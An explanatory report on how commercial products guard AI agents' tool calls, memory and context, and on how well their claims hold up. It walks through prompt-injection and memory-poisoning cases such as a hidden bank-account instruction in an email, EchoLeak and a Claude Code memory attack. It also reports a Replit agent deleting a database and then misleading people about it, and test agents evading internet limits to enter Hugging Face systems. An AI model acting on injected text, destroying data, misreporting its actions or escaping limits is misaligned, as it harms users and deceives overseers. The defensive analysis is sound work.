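# How commercial security products protect AI agents' tool calls, memory and loaded context, and how far their claims hold up

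## What agents load, remember and do, and what security vendors promise

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes the task or someone stops it. Businesses give agents access to mailboxes, customer databases and payment systems, often with the permissions of the employee who would otherwise do the work. A market has developed for products that secure these agents. On 20 November 2026 the Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 such tools, 42 of them open source. The products attach to different parts of the loop, so it helps to follow one agent through a small job before looking at what the products do.

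### A refund, step by step

Suppose an online marketplace charges its suppliers a monthly listing fee. One supplier, a pottery firm, emails to complain that it paid twice in March. A marketplace employee tells the company's AI assistant to deal with the email.

Before the assistant's loop begins, the program that runs the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next step. The initial context holds the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and a short description of every tool the assistant may use.

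1. The model produces a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function. This one fetches the email. The model cannot open a mailbox itself; the surrounding program does that and pastes the email into the context. An outsider's words have now entered the context.
2. A further tool call looks up the supplier's contract. Its clauses on fees and refunds join the email.
3. The assistant checks its memory, meaning information it stored in one session and can read back in a later one. A note from last year records that the pottery firm wants refunds paid to its bank and not credited to its account. This is a memory read.
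4. The model calls the payment tool with an amount and a bank account number. Money moves.
5. The assistant stores a new note, that it refunded the March fee, and reports back to the employee. This is a memory write.

The first three steps mostly add text. Step 4 changes something in the world, and closing the chat window doesn't undo it. What the assistant writes in step 5 will reappear at step 3 of some later job, long after the email that prompted it is gone.

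### How an email takes over an agent

Suppose the email also contains a sentence, formatted so that a person would not notice it, saying that the supplier has changed banks and the refund should go to a new account. If the assistant complies, it has been tricked by an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in content and treats them as if its user had given them. The attack is possible because the company's rules, the employee's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as text in one context, and the model cannot reliably tell which to obey.

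*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on emerging threats, describes a real case of this kind, EchoLeak. An attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize the thread, Copilot could instead gather earlier messages and attachments and send them outside the company. The attack used the user's own permissions and did not require the user to click on anything.

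A chatbot misled by the same sentence would produce a bad summary, which could do harm if someone believed it, but a person would still have to act on it before any money moved. With an agent, that step is often missing. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* says agent failures are rarely "bad output" and are instead "bad outcomes". These outcomes are also hard to spot from outside, because a hijacked assistant uses a valid login and a tool it is allowed to use, so the payment system receives what looks like an ordinary refund request.

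An agent can do this sort of damage without an attacker. Sotiropoulos also recounts how a coding agent at Replit, a software company, invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. So a product that detects only attacks covers only part of the problem.

### Where the tools and instructions come from

A common way to connect the assistant to the mailbox, the contracts and the payment system is MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard by which agents discover and call tools offered by outside servers. The official MCP specification divides the work among a host (the application the employee uses), a client (a connector inside that application) and a server (which offers tools, data and ready-made prompts).

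When the marketplace connects its assistant to a payment firm's MCP server, the assistant receives a list of functions, each described in ordinary language. These descriptions normally go into the model's context so that it knows when to use each function. Whoever runs the server can therefore add text to the context before the model calls any tool. Under the MCP specification, developers should treat the descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and must obtain the user's explicit consent before any tool runs. The protocol cannot enforce either rule, so each application has to build its own safeguards. Someone also has to decide which servers to trust, and many security vendors sell products to help with that decision.

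Skills are the other common add-on. A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. The marketplace might have one for supplier refunds that lists the approval limits and the order of checks. Anthropic developed the format and released it as an open standard. According to the Agent Skills documentation, an agent first loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the bundled scripts if needed.

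Attackers can manipulate an agent more easily through a skill than through an email, because the agent opens a skill to follow its instructions, whereas in an email they have to disguise an instruction as part of the message. A skill's full text also loads late, so someone who reviews only the names and descriptions has not yet seen the instructions the agent will follow.

### The OWASP list

Most vendors describe these dangers in terms taken from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community led by a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance. Companies have long used its top-ten lists as a baseline for their security programmes. In December 2025 it released a list for agents, which it says drew on more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The table paraphrases the ten entries and adds the incidents that Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario gave as examples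 at the launch in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025).

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text redirects the agent's goal | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent borrows or inherits more access than the task needs | – |
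| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, server or plug-in carries tampered content | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs code that serves an attacker | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False material in stored information biases later work | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from one another | – |
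| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | – |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent vouches for it | – |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent drifts from its purpose or works against it | Replit |

"These are not theoretical risks", Sotiropoulos and colleagues write, and they name a case for six of the ten. Their post describes the other four without naming a case.

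ASI06 covers memory, the part of the loop that older security tools had least reason to watch. Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in an agent's memory so that they affect later sessions. OWASP's entry also covers the document stores that an agent searches for relevant passages. In the refund example, the attacker's email would get the assistant to save a new bank account for the pottery firm instead of asking for money, and next month's legitimate refund would go to that account. Sotiropoulos describes a similar case in his slides, in which a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to vouch for a fraudulent supplier payment and a finance clerk approves it because the assistant vouched for it.

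In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a co-lead of the ASI06 entry reports that he and colleagues at Cisco got content from a software project into the persistent memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The content could then steer the agent in other projects and after a reboot. Anthropic closed that path in version 2.1.50. He says it is still unknown how many other agents treat their own notes as trusted in the same way.

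Security companies helped to write the list. Zenity's chief technology officer and a Cisco director sat on its expert review board, and the OWASP (2025) press release includes praise from Palo Alto Networks, Lasso Security and other companies that sell protection against the listed risks. Their involvement is understandable because they see the attacks, but it has also led vendors to market their products by entry number. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, Palo Alto Networks matches features of its Prisma AIRS platform to the entries. For ASI06, it writes that the product can inspect retrieved data and tool definitions "for evidence of poisoning". Buyers can use this matching to see which risk a feature is meant to address, but not how often it catches an attack.

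### Six kinds of product

The Agent Security Index sorts its 102 tools into six categories, and the refund assistant could use something from each.

Content filters (17 tools) try to detect attacks in text entering or leaving the model. Many use a classifier, a model that scores text as safe or as an attack. A filter would check the supplier's email before the assistant reads it. Another 17 tools are gateways and scanners for MCP. A gateway is a server that carries the agent's tool traffic and can inspect or block it, so it could stop the payment call. A scanner checks a tool server or skill for signs of malice, usually before the agent uses it, so it would have run before the email arrived.

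Runtime and inventory platforms are the largest group, with 23 tools. They find the agents running in a company, including those a department set up without asking, monitor what the agents do and apply policy to them. Identity products (16) give an agent its own credentials and limit what those credentials can access, so that a refund assistant cannot also read the payroll. Red-team tools (16) attack the agent to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Audit tools (13) record each step the agent takes, and the marketplace would use these records when the pottery firm asks where its money went.

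The index is a good guide to what is on sale, but its categories overlap. For example, it lists Fortinet's FortiAIGate under filters, although the product is a gateway that also checks MCP tool calls. The index's checking is also limited. Its editors compare every listing with the vendor's website, but the entries for the best-known filters are still labelled "Lab: pending".

### How the suites came together

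Few of the large security companies built all this themselves. The index marks 28 of its tools as acquired or owned by a parent company, and the biggest deals happened within about two years.

Cisco completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence in September 2024, according to an update to its *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024), and now describes the start-up's work as foundational to its AI Defense product. Palo Alto Networks has made at least two such purchases. It announced in *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025) that it had completed its purchase of Protect AI, whose tools scan models and test them for weaknesses. Three months later it launched Prisma AIRS 2.0 and declared the integration complete (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). In May 2026 it closed the purchase of Portkey, which makes a gateway for AI traffic (Palo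 Alto Networks, 2026).

Acquisitions clustered in August and September 2025. SentinelOne announced on 5 August that it would buy Prompt Security, for a reported $250 million to $300 million according to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025). CrowdStrike (2025) said on 15 September that it intended to buy Pangea. The next day, Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera, for an estimated $300 million according to Ynet's *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*. F5 (2025) completed its purchase of CalypsoAI by the end of the month, for $180 million according to Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI*. The first three deals had yet to close when they were announced, but the index now lists all three start-ups' products as acquired or parent-owned.

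Product name changes make test results harder to interpret. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, and CalypsoAI's product is now F5 AI Guardrails. An independent test of Lakera Guard from before Check Point bought Lakera measured only one component of what Check Point sells today, possibly in an older version, so its result doesn't apply to the whole suite.

### One platform for everything

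Having bought the component products, the vendors now market them as complete platforms. Palo Alto Networks' buyer's guide, *Best Agentic AI Security Solutions for 2026*, defines the field as securing "the prompts agents receive, the memory they reason from", their tool calls and MCP connections, their identities and permissions, and the actions they take. In *Agent Security*, the company offers to "replace fragmented point solutions with a unified platform". CrowdStrike (2025) calls its Falcon AI Detection and Response, released that December, a platform that "secures every layer of enterprise AI". Check Point promises "a full end-to-end AI security stack".

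Shared records can reveal attacks that separate tools miss. In the hijacked refund, a filter may have rated one sentence in the email as slightly odd, while the identity system recorded a valid login and the payment system recorded a normal refund. None of the three had grounds to raise an alarm, and only someone who could compare their records would see a theft. Palo Alto Networks argues in its guide that separate consoles leave staff to make such connections by hand, slowly and with gaps. That is a good reason to want shared records, but it doesn't show that any particular detector in the suite is accurate. A suite assembled through acquisitions can also share a brand and a dashboard well before its parts share data. The legal notice under the Portkey announcement states that unreleased features may arrive late or never, and that customers should base their purchases on what is available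 now.

The phrase "agentic AI security" can also mean either security work done by agents or the protection of agents, so a buyer can waste time on the wrong kind of product. The product at the top of Palo Alto Networks' guide, its own Cortex AgentiX, is largely a set of agents that do security work, such as investigating suspicious emails. Protecting the marketplace's refund assistant is a different job. SentinelOne's *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* does make the distinction, describing the company's move as one "from AI for security to security for AI".

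### Seeing, recognising, stopping

A claim to "secure" prompts, memory and tool calls can mean that the product sees an event, recognises an attack or stops the harm. CrowdStrike's feature headings happen to match these three meanings: "See AI Everywhere", "Block Prompt Injection Attacks" and "Stop Risky AI Use in Real Time". A product can see the supplier's email but classify it as harmless, or recognise the attack but only file an alert while the money is sent. A simple rule can also stop a theft that no product recognised.

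Claims about which events a product monitors are the easiest to check. SentinelOne writes that Prompt Security's gateway sits in front of more than 13,000 known MCP servers, "intercepting every call, prompt template, and response". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* states that the company's products "inspect every memory write". Testing these claims doesn't require an attack. The marketplace can have its assistant read an email, save a note and call a tool by each route it has, then look for those events in the product's log. A missing event disproves the claim to cover "every" one. Which events a product can record depends largely on where it sits in the agent's loop.

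A product that recognizes attacks should be judged on both its recall, the share of real attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Check Point says Lakera's platform has detection rates above 98 percent and false positives below 0.5 percent, but its announcement doesn't describe the test behind these figures. Even if they are accurate, most alarms can still be false. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails a day and 10 of them carry an attack. At exactly 98 percent and 0.5 percent, the product would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 50 harmless emails, so about five in six alarms would be false.

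The attacks a product misses also matter, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of getting through, fifty attempts would give the attacker a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a clever attacker learns from each failure and a clumsy one repeats it. A buyer cannot tell from a single percentage which kind of attacker the vendor tested against.

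The marketplace is paying to stop the harm, and a detection score can make that protection look worse or better than it is. If the payment tool accepts only the bank account written in the contract, the hijacked refund fails even if every filter passed the email. A filter that correctly flags the email does not prevent the theft if its warning reaches an analyst after the transfer. Testing this promise requires running the whole agent under attack, with and without the product, and comparing the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The test also has to count how many honest refunds the assistant still completes, because a product that blocked every payment would bring the attack success rate to zero.

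## Where a product sits in the agent's loop and what it can see

A product can only check the data that reaches it. Its interception point is the place in the agent's loop where it receives data and can act on it. Products that guard a running agent use five main interception points.

| Interception point | What arrives | What the product can do | What never reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library in the agent's code | Whatever the developers pass to it, such as an email or a planned payment | Allow, block, edit or log | Any step where the developers left out the check |
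| A gateway | Tool calls and results on the route it carries | Allow, block, edit or log | Built-in tools and direct connections that take another route |
| A callback from the agent platform | The data the platform's owner decided to share | The responses the owner decided to accept | Everything that happens between callbacks |
| A hook on the user's computer | The planned command or tool call, sometimes its result | Usually allow or block, sometimes edit | Agents on other computers, and the inner workings of a script once it runs |
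| Operating-system event records | Files opened, programs started, network connections made | Log and raise alarms; some systems also block | The text the model read and the reason for an action |

A library gives the most control because it runs inside the agent's program, where it can cut a sentence out of the supplier's email before the model reads it. But it depends heavily on the developers. If they check emails and forget contracts, the model reads the contracts unchecked, and an agent that another department bought ready-made won't contain their checks.

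With a gateway, a company can apply one set of rules to many agents without rewriting them. But many agents, especially coding agents, come with their own tools for running commands, reading files and fetching web pages, and calls to those tools don't go through an MCP server. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 test sessions in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, and 2,068 of them (51 percent) involved no MCP server. A gateway that carries only MCP traffic would have had nothing to inspect in those sessions. The researchers chose the mix of sessions themselves, so the share in an ordinary company could be quite different.

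A hook is a small program that the agent application starts at set moments, for example just before it runs a command. It covers built-in tools if the application supports that, but it receives the command only as the agent wrote it. If the command launches a script, the hook has finished its check before the script opens its first file. Operating-system records cover what the script does next, because every program must go through the operating system to open a file or send data. But these records lack context, so they show a connection to a bank but not who asked for the payment.

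The callback is the hardest of the five to judge from outside, because another company decides what the security product receives. But the whole arrangement is public in one case.

### Copilot Studio's question before each tool call

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building custom agents, has a callback named external threat detection that several security vendors use. Microsoft publishes the message format, so anyone can compare a vendor's promises with the data the vendor receives.

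Each time the agent is about to use a tool, Copilot Studio sends a request to a web address that the vendor runs. The request has four required parts: the planner context, the tool's definition, the input values the agent has chosen, and metadata that identifies the agent and the conversation. The planner context must contain the user's message. It may also contain the agent's explanation for picking the tool, recent chat messages and the outputs of recent tools. The request has no dedicated field for memory.

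In Microsoft's worked example, a user asks the agent to email a customer and, when the agent asks which one, names John Doe. An earlier tool has already found Doe's address. The agent now plans to send the message with his address in the "to" field and a stranger's in the blind-copy field. The security product's response is that the platform should block the action because the blind-copy address is noncompliant.

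The answer can contain only a yes or no, a reason and some diagnostic notes. The product can't send back a corrected email, so it can't remove the stranger and let the message go to John Doe. Microsoft writes in its set-up guide that when a tool call is blocked, the agent immediately stops processing and notifies the user, so a false alarm on one step may end the whole job.

Suppose the refund assistant ran on Copilot Studio. The first request to the security product would describe the plan to fetch the supplier's email, but it would not include the email's contents. The second request, sent when the assistant is about to look up the contract, could include that text as an earlier tool output. By the time of the payment, the product could have the email, the contract and the proposed bank account, which is enough to detect that the account appears in the email but not in the contract. However,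 it would need the optional fields for this. Microsoft says these hold "recent" outputs but doesn't say how many, so in a long job the email might no longer be included.

Even when every field is filled, the outside product can't see everything the agent does. If the assistant reads a poisoned document and then answers the employee without calling another tool, Copilot Studio sends no request, so the outside product never receives the document. Microsoft says that custom agents have built-in protection against injected prompts and that the external check is an addition to it. Copilot Studio also sends requests only for agents whose model picks the tools, which excludes "classic" agents that follow fixed paths written by a person.

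### When no answer comes

The vendor has one second for the network round trip and the analysis, which rules out slow methods such as having a large model reason at length about a long conversation.

If the security check doesn't answer within one second, the platform can either let the action through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Microsoft has given two accounts of which one Copilot Studio does. Its set-up guide describes a setting that lets administrators choose what happens when the outside system returns an error or "doesn't respond in time". The default is to let the agent continue, and the alternative is to block. But a later note in the same guide says the agent runs the tool as planned after one second, and doesn't mention the setting. Microsoft likewise tells vendors, in the developer documentation online in June 2026, that the agent will treat a late answer as "allow".

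According to a later vendor guide, CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* (online in November 2026), Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the customer configured, allow or block. This fits Microsoft's description of the setting. The two unqualified statements probably describe the default, or date from before the setting existed. Customers can very likely make the check fail closed, but it fails open for anyone who leaves the setting alone. A customer who needs to be sure can find out in an afternoon by connecting a test agent to a service that always replies late.

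The default matters because administrators follow setup instructions. CrowdStrike's guide explains both options and labels them fail-open and fail-closed. Zenity's steps go straight from entering the web address to "Save changes". Those steps may be older than the setting, but an administrator who follows them today would leave it on "allow" without having chosen it.

If the check fails closed, a minute of slow responses from the security vendor would stop every connected agent from using its tools, and staff who lose their assistants often enough will ask someone to turn the check off. If it fails open, the agents would keep working unchecked during that minute, and their users would probably notice nothing. Microsoft lets administrators configure the connection separately for each environment (a group of agents and data under common settings), so a company can choose differently for different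 agents. It could put the refund assistant in an environment that blocks tool calls when the vendor is slow, and an assistant that only looks up office opening hours in one that allows them.

### Three vendors on the same interface

CrowdStrike, Zenity and Palo Alto Networks all connect through this callback, and they describe what they do with it quite differently.

CrowdStrike describes the narrowest check. Its product examines only the tool's name and input values, although it also receives the user's prompt, the chat history, the agent's reasoning and earlier tool outputs. That could be enough in Microsoft's email example, since the stranger's address is one of the inputs. It probably wouldn't be enough in the refund example, because nothing in the payment tool's name, the amount or the account number shows that the account number came from the email.

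CrowdStrike's explanation for ignoring the user's prompt is that it has already gone to the model by the time Copilot Studio asks about the planned tool call. That is true, and it's a good reason not to try to block the prompt, but it's a weaker reason to ignore it, because the conversation is the best evidence of whether the user wanted the call. CrowdStrike does log the latest user message, the conversation history and the tool inputs, so an investigator could read them afterwards. It doesn't list earlier tool outputs in what it logs, and in the refund example those contain the attacker's words.

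Some CrowdStrike rules edit text instead of blocking it, for instance by masking sensitive data. According to the same guide, Copilot Studio can't accept an edited call, so on this connection these rules only report what they find and allow the request. If a customer carried over a rule that masks card numbers elsewhere, it would report the card number but still let it go out.

Zenity says it receives the recent prompt, the chat history, the outputs of earlier tools, the agent's reasoning and the planned inputs "for evaluation", and that it analyses this context to allow or block each call. The interface can supply all of this data, so Zenity could compare the account in the email with the one in the contract. How often it would spot the difference within a second depends on its detection methods, and its description gives no detection rate.

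Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS Integrates with Microsoft Copilot Studio for AI Security* (2025) makes the broadest promise, that the product "specifically stops identity impersonation, memory manipulation and tool misuse". The claim to address tool misuse is fair here, because the callback comes before every tool call and a block prevents the call.

The claim to protect against memory manipulation is harder to reconcile with the interface. A product can refuse a memory write if the agent saves its notes by calling a tool, because the write arrives as a planned call. If the platform saves notes another way, it sends no request. Similarly, when an agent reads back a poisoned note, the note reaches the security product only if a tool fetched it or its contents appear in the chat. Palo Alto Networks also describes features outside the callback, such as mapping an agent's permissions and logging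 its activity, and the memory claim may rest partly on those, but the announcement describes no feature that checks stored notes. A buyer should ask which event triggers the memory protection.

### Attacks spread over several steps

In all three integrations, the vendor judges one planned call at a time. Some attacks consist of calls that each look normal on their own. For example, an agent may have good reason to read a configuration file that contains passwords or to contact an outside server, but contacting the server soon after reading the file is a classic sign of theft.

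In late October 2026 Cisco released Project Quarry. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for detecting attacks that emerge only across a sequence of harmless-looking actions. Security teams have long shared similar rules for network traffic and malicious files, and Cisco wants a common format for agents. Quarry's rules run over the ordered record of a session's messages, tool calls, command results and MCP exchanges.

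The password example is one of Cisco's own. Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* explains that Quarry turns each rule into a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events come in. In this example, the automaton raises an alert if the agent reads a credentials file and an outside request follows within four steps. Quarry checks the rules for errors when it loads them. A rule may also use a classifier or a language model to judge one condition, such as whether a text contains a suspicious instruction, while the automaton tracks the order of events.

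Rules based only on the order of events can flag legitimate work. A rule that fired whenever a payment followed an outside email would catch the hijacked refund, but also every legitimate refund that began with a supplier's complaint. Checking a longer window of activity catches slower sequences but takes in more ordinary work. These rules are most useful for combinations of events that are rare in legitimate jobs, and each company has to find out which combinations are rare for its own agents.

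Quarry finds sequences but doesn't stop them itself. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*, reports that Quarry returns the operations and text fragments that triggered a rule, and that other components can then warn, block or quarantine. Cisco already uses Quarry in AI Defense and plans to add it to DefenseClaw, an open-source tool that, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), checks an agent's tools and plug-ins for security problems and tracks how they change.

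The case for watching sequences of actions got much stronger in July 2026. During tests at OpenAI, Antipov writes, AI agents got around limits on their internet access, found exposed credentials and spent about two and a half days inside the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Specialists later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and most looked like normal operations. Cisco used the published timeline to work out where Quarry might have raised an alert, but has not run Quarry on the real logs. The revealing steps are much easier to pick out once the outcome is known than to find among 17,600 actions, so the exercise illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how well Quarry detects such attacks.

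Like any other product, Quarry is limited by the source of its records. Copilot Studio's callback would give it usable data, because every request carries a conversation identifier that a vendor could use to link stored requests. Those links would stop at the end of the conversation, so if an agent saved a false note in March and used it in a later conversation in April, the two events would be in separate records. A record of tool calls also covers only what the agent asked for. If someone has tampered with a tool so that it reads the password file and sends it away during an ordinary call, the agent's record shows only the call.

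### Watching from underneath

King and colleagues, at the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, studied how much the operating system's records add in cases like that. A system call is a request a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or send data. The researchers ran an agent through thousands of sessions and collected the system calls, the list of available tools and the full transcript of the agent's conversation and actions from each.

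The agent was Claude Code, running Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Every session ran in a fresh, isolated container, so the researchers could be certain which system calls belonged to it. Sessions averaged about 3,500 system calls. The attacks arrived by six routes: tampered MCP servers, files, web pages, the user's own request, poisoned memory files, and documents or chains of several tools. The researchers counted a session as malicious only if the attack ran and had its intended effect. The harmless sessions also started programs, searched files and contacted outside addresses, so a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing such activity.

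They then tested ten detectors, giving each one the application's records alone, the kernel's records alone, or both. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious session higher than a randomly chosen non-malicious one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. In the harder version of the test, they left one family of attacks out of the training data and scored the detector on that family, repeating this for seven families.

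XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.750 on unfamiliar attacks with kernel records alone and 0.850 with both kernel and application records. All ten detectors did better with both than with application records alone. But adding application records to kernel records didn't help every detector. The best result, 0.922, came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that the researchers had trained further on kernel records only. Adding application records lowered its score to 0.791. The researchers think it overfitted to details of the training transcripts.

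Results differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The figures below are means over the ten detectors in the easier test, where the training data included every kind of attack.

| Attack | Application records | Kernel records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool silently copies secrets into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Instructions in a retrieved document | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
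| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In the first row, a tampered tool reads and copies a secret. Neither action appears in the transcript, so detectors that used only application records did little better than chance. A gateway or callback would have the same difficulty, since it too receives the call and the result but not what the tool did in between. The attack in the third row is instead hard to detect from system calls, because it works by changing what the agent reads and writes and leaves few unusual ones.

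Scores in practice are likely to be lower than 0.922. The Llama detector could read the actual network addresses and temporary file names in each session. When the researchers masked most of these and retrained it, its score fell to 0.759. The masking removed some legitimate evidence about where data went, but the detector may also have relied on names that another attacker wouldn't use. On 592 sessions with a different model and a different agent program, XGBoost still scored 0.842 with both kinds of record, and Llama scored 0.849 with kernel records, but a third detector, TabPFN, dropped to 0.662. The researchers traced that drop mainly to one measurement, the number of temporary files, which reflected how Claude Code works more than whether an attack was present.

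The detectors also scored sessions only after they had finished, when the refund would already have gone out. The researchers name three classes of attack that leave no trace in either kind of record. Their method of tying system calls to a session requires the agent to start inside its own container or something similar. The study does not cover agents built into desktop applications. When an agent runs on a software company's servers, as Copilot Studio agents do, the customer would normally have no access to the kernel records.

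### A scanner and a rule engine on the same sessions

King and colleagues also ran two free tools that a security team could install today. One was Cisco's mcp-scanner, which inspects the list of tools an MCP server advertises. They gave it the 1,871 sessions with tampered MCP servers. Of those sessions, 731 were malicious. Each detector ran at its normal threshold.

| Detector | Evidence | Recall | False positive rate |
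|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco mcp-scanner, pattern rules only | Advertised tool list | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, a language model as judge | Both kinds of record | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| TabPFN | Both kinds of record | 91.7% | 4.0% |
| XGBoost | Both kinds of record | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, further trained | Kernel records | 98.1% | 2.6% |

On these numbers, the scanner did no better than chance, flagging malicious sessions about as often as the rest. However, the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The three trained detectors had learned from other sessions in the same collection, and Qwen had seen labelled examples from it, while the scanner had not been adapted to it. The researchers also used only the scanner's pattern-matching rules and left its optional language-model analysis switched off.

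The false positive rate of 16.3 percent needs the most careful interpretation, because some of those alarms may be correct. The 1,140 sessions counted as negatives included some in which the server was poisoned but the agent never used the poisoned part, or used it without the expected effect. An alarm in one of those sessions is an error if the tool is meant to detect attacks that happened, but correct if it is meant to find bad servers, as a scanner is.

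Better rules alone wouldn't fix the low recall, because 52 of the 82 malicious server modifications in this part of the collection changed only what the server did and left its advertised tool list byte-for-byte identical. No program that reads only the list can find those. Many of the others worded their instructions differently from the patterns the scanner looks for, and a language model might have helped there. The scanner still caught 41 attacks that Qwen, the weakest of the four detectors, missed, but only one that the trained Llama model missed.

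The second tool, Falco, a widely used rule engine for Linux computers, failed in the opposite direction. The researchers applied the default rules that their recordings could support to the whole collection, and at least one rule fired in every session, so recall and the false positive rate were both 100 percent. Counting how many different rules fired barely helped, with an AUROC of 0.572 on the held-out attack families.

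Falco's default rules are designed for servers, where a program that opens a command shell, reads system account files or writes hidden temporary files is suspicious. Claude Code does all three during normal work. A few rules did help somewhat to distinguish malicious sessions from benign ones. The rule for connections to unusual network ports fired in 13.4 percent of malicious sessions and 4.6 percent of benign ones. A team that wanted to use Falco for agents would first have to record what its own agents do on an ordinary day, then start from rules like that one.

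## Screening documents and tool results before the model reads them

A security product that screens the supplier's email has to tell an attack from an ordinary complaint. Many products use a content filter for this, partly because a company can add one without changing the model.

### From text to verdict

A classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the filter first checks the email's length and cuts, splits or rejects it if it is too long. The classifier, trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, then scores the remaining text, often from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like an attack. If the score reaches a threshold that the vendor or customer set in advance, the filter treats the text as an attack and blocks it, edits it or just records it. Otherwise, the filter lets the text through.

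This table gives invented scores for eight texts the refund assistant might read in one morning. The last three columns show the verdict at three thresholds.

| Text | Attack? | Score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email ordering the assistant to drop its rules and pay a stranger | Yes | 0.97 | Block | Block | Block |
| Email with a hidden line about a new bank account | Yes | 0.64 | Pass | Block | Block |
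| Invoice citing a refund policy that doesn't exist | Yes | 0.35 | Pass | Pass | Block |
| Security newsletter that quotes an attack | No | 0.88 | Pass | Block | Block |
| "Please ignore my last email and use this invoice" | No | 0.52 | Pass | Pass | Block |
| A colleague's to-do list | No | 0.33 | Pass | Pass | Block |
| Complaint about a double fee | No | 0.04 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Supplier contract | No | 0.02 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
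| **Missed attacks** | | | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **False alarms** | | | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

No threshold classifies all eight texts correctly, because the newsletter scores higher than two of the attacks. Only a better classifier could fix that. The customer can only choose which mistakes to accept. Real mail contains far more harmless texts than this table does, so a low threshold would cause more false alarms than the table suggests.

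Google's filter, Model Armor, replaces the number with three settings. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, "High" flags only near-certain attacks and carries a very low risk of false alarms, while "Low and above" flags anything slightly suspicious. Google suggests starting with "Medium" for prompt injection, but suggests "High" for its own Gemini Enterprise product to avoid false alarms. The names are easy to misread because "High", which refers to the confidence required before the filter reacts, is the most lenient setting. In Amazon's filter, "High" is the strictest "strength" setting.

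Changing the detection threshold has little effect on some classifiers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, used a threshold of 0.5 for PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, because its scores mostly fall below 0.2 or above 0.8. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would therefore change few classifications. An attack that PromptGuard misses has probably scored about the same as harmless text, so a stricter threshold wouldn't catch it either.

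### Editing instead of blocking

If a filter blocks a whole email because of one suspicious sentence, the assistant also loses content it needs, such as a supplier's complaint. DataFilter, which Wang and colleagues built at UC Berkeley and the Saudi research institute KACST, removes the suspicious sentence and passes on the rest.

To train the filter, they started from about 19,000 ordinary examples, each with an instruction and some data to apply it to. They inserted an unrelated instruction into the data and trained a small language model to return the data without it. They also included untouched examples so that the model learned to leave harmless text unchanged. The filter receives the user's request along with the data, which helps it distinguish inserted instructions from text the task needs. For example, if a user asks for a summary of the week's tasks, the filter should keep the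 commands in their to-do list. When a tool result has a fixed structure, the filter cleans each field separately and reassembles the result so that the agent's program can still read it.

On fixed sets of attacks, DataFilter reduced average attack success from over 40 percent to about 2 percent, and the protected models performed only about 1 percent worse on ordinary tasks. The researchers did not test it against the strongest automated attacks, and acknowledge it may be vulnerable to sophisticated attackers, like every other existing defence.

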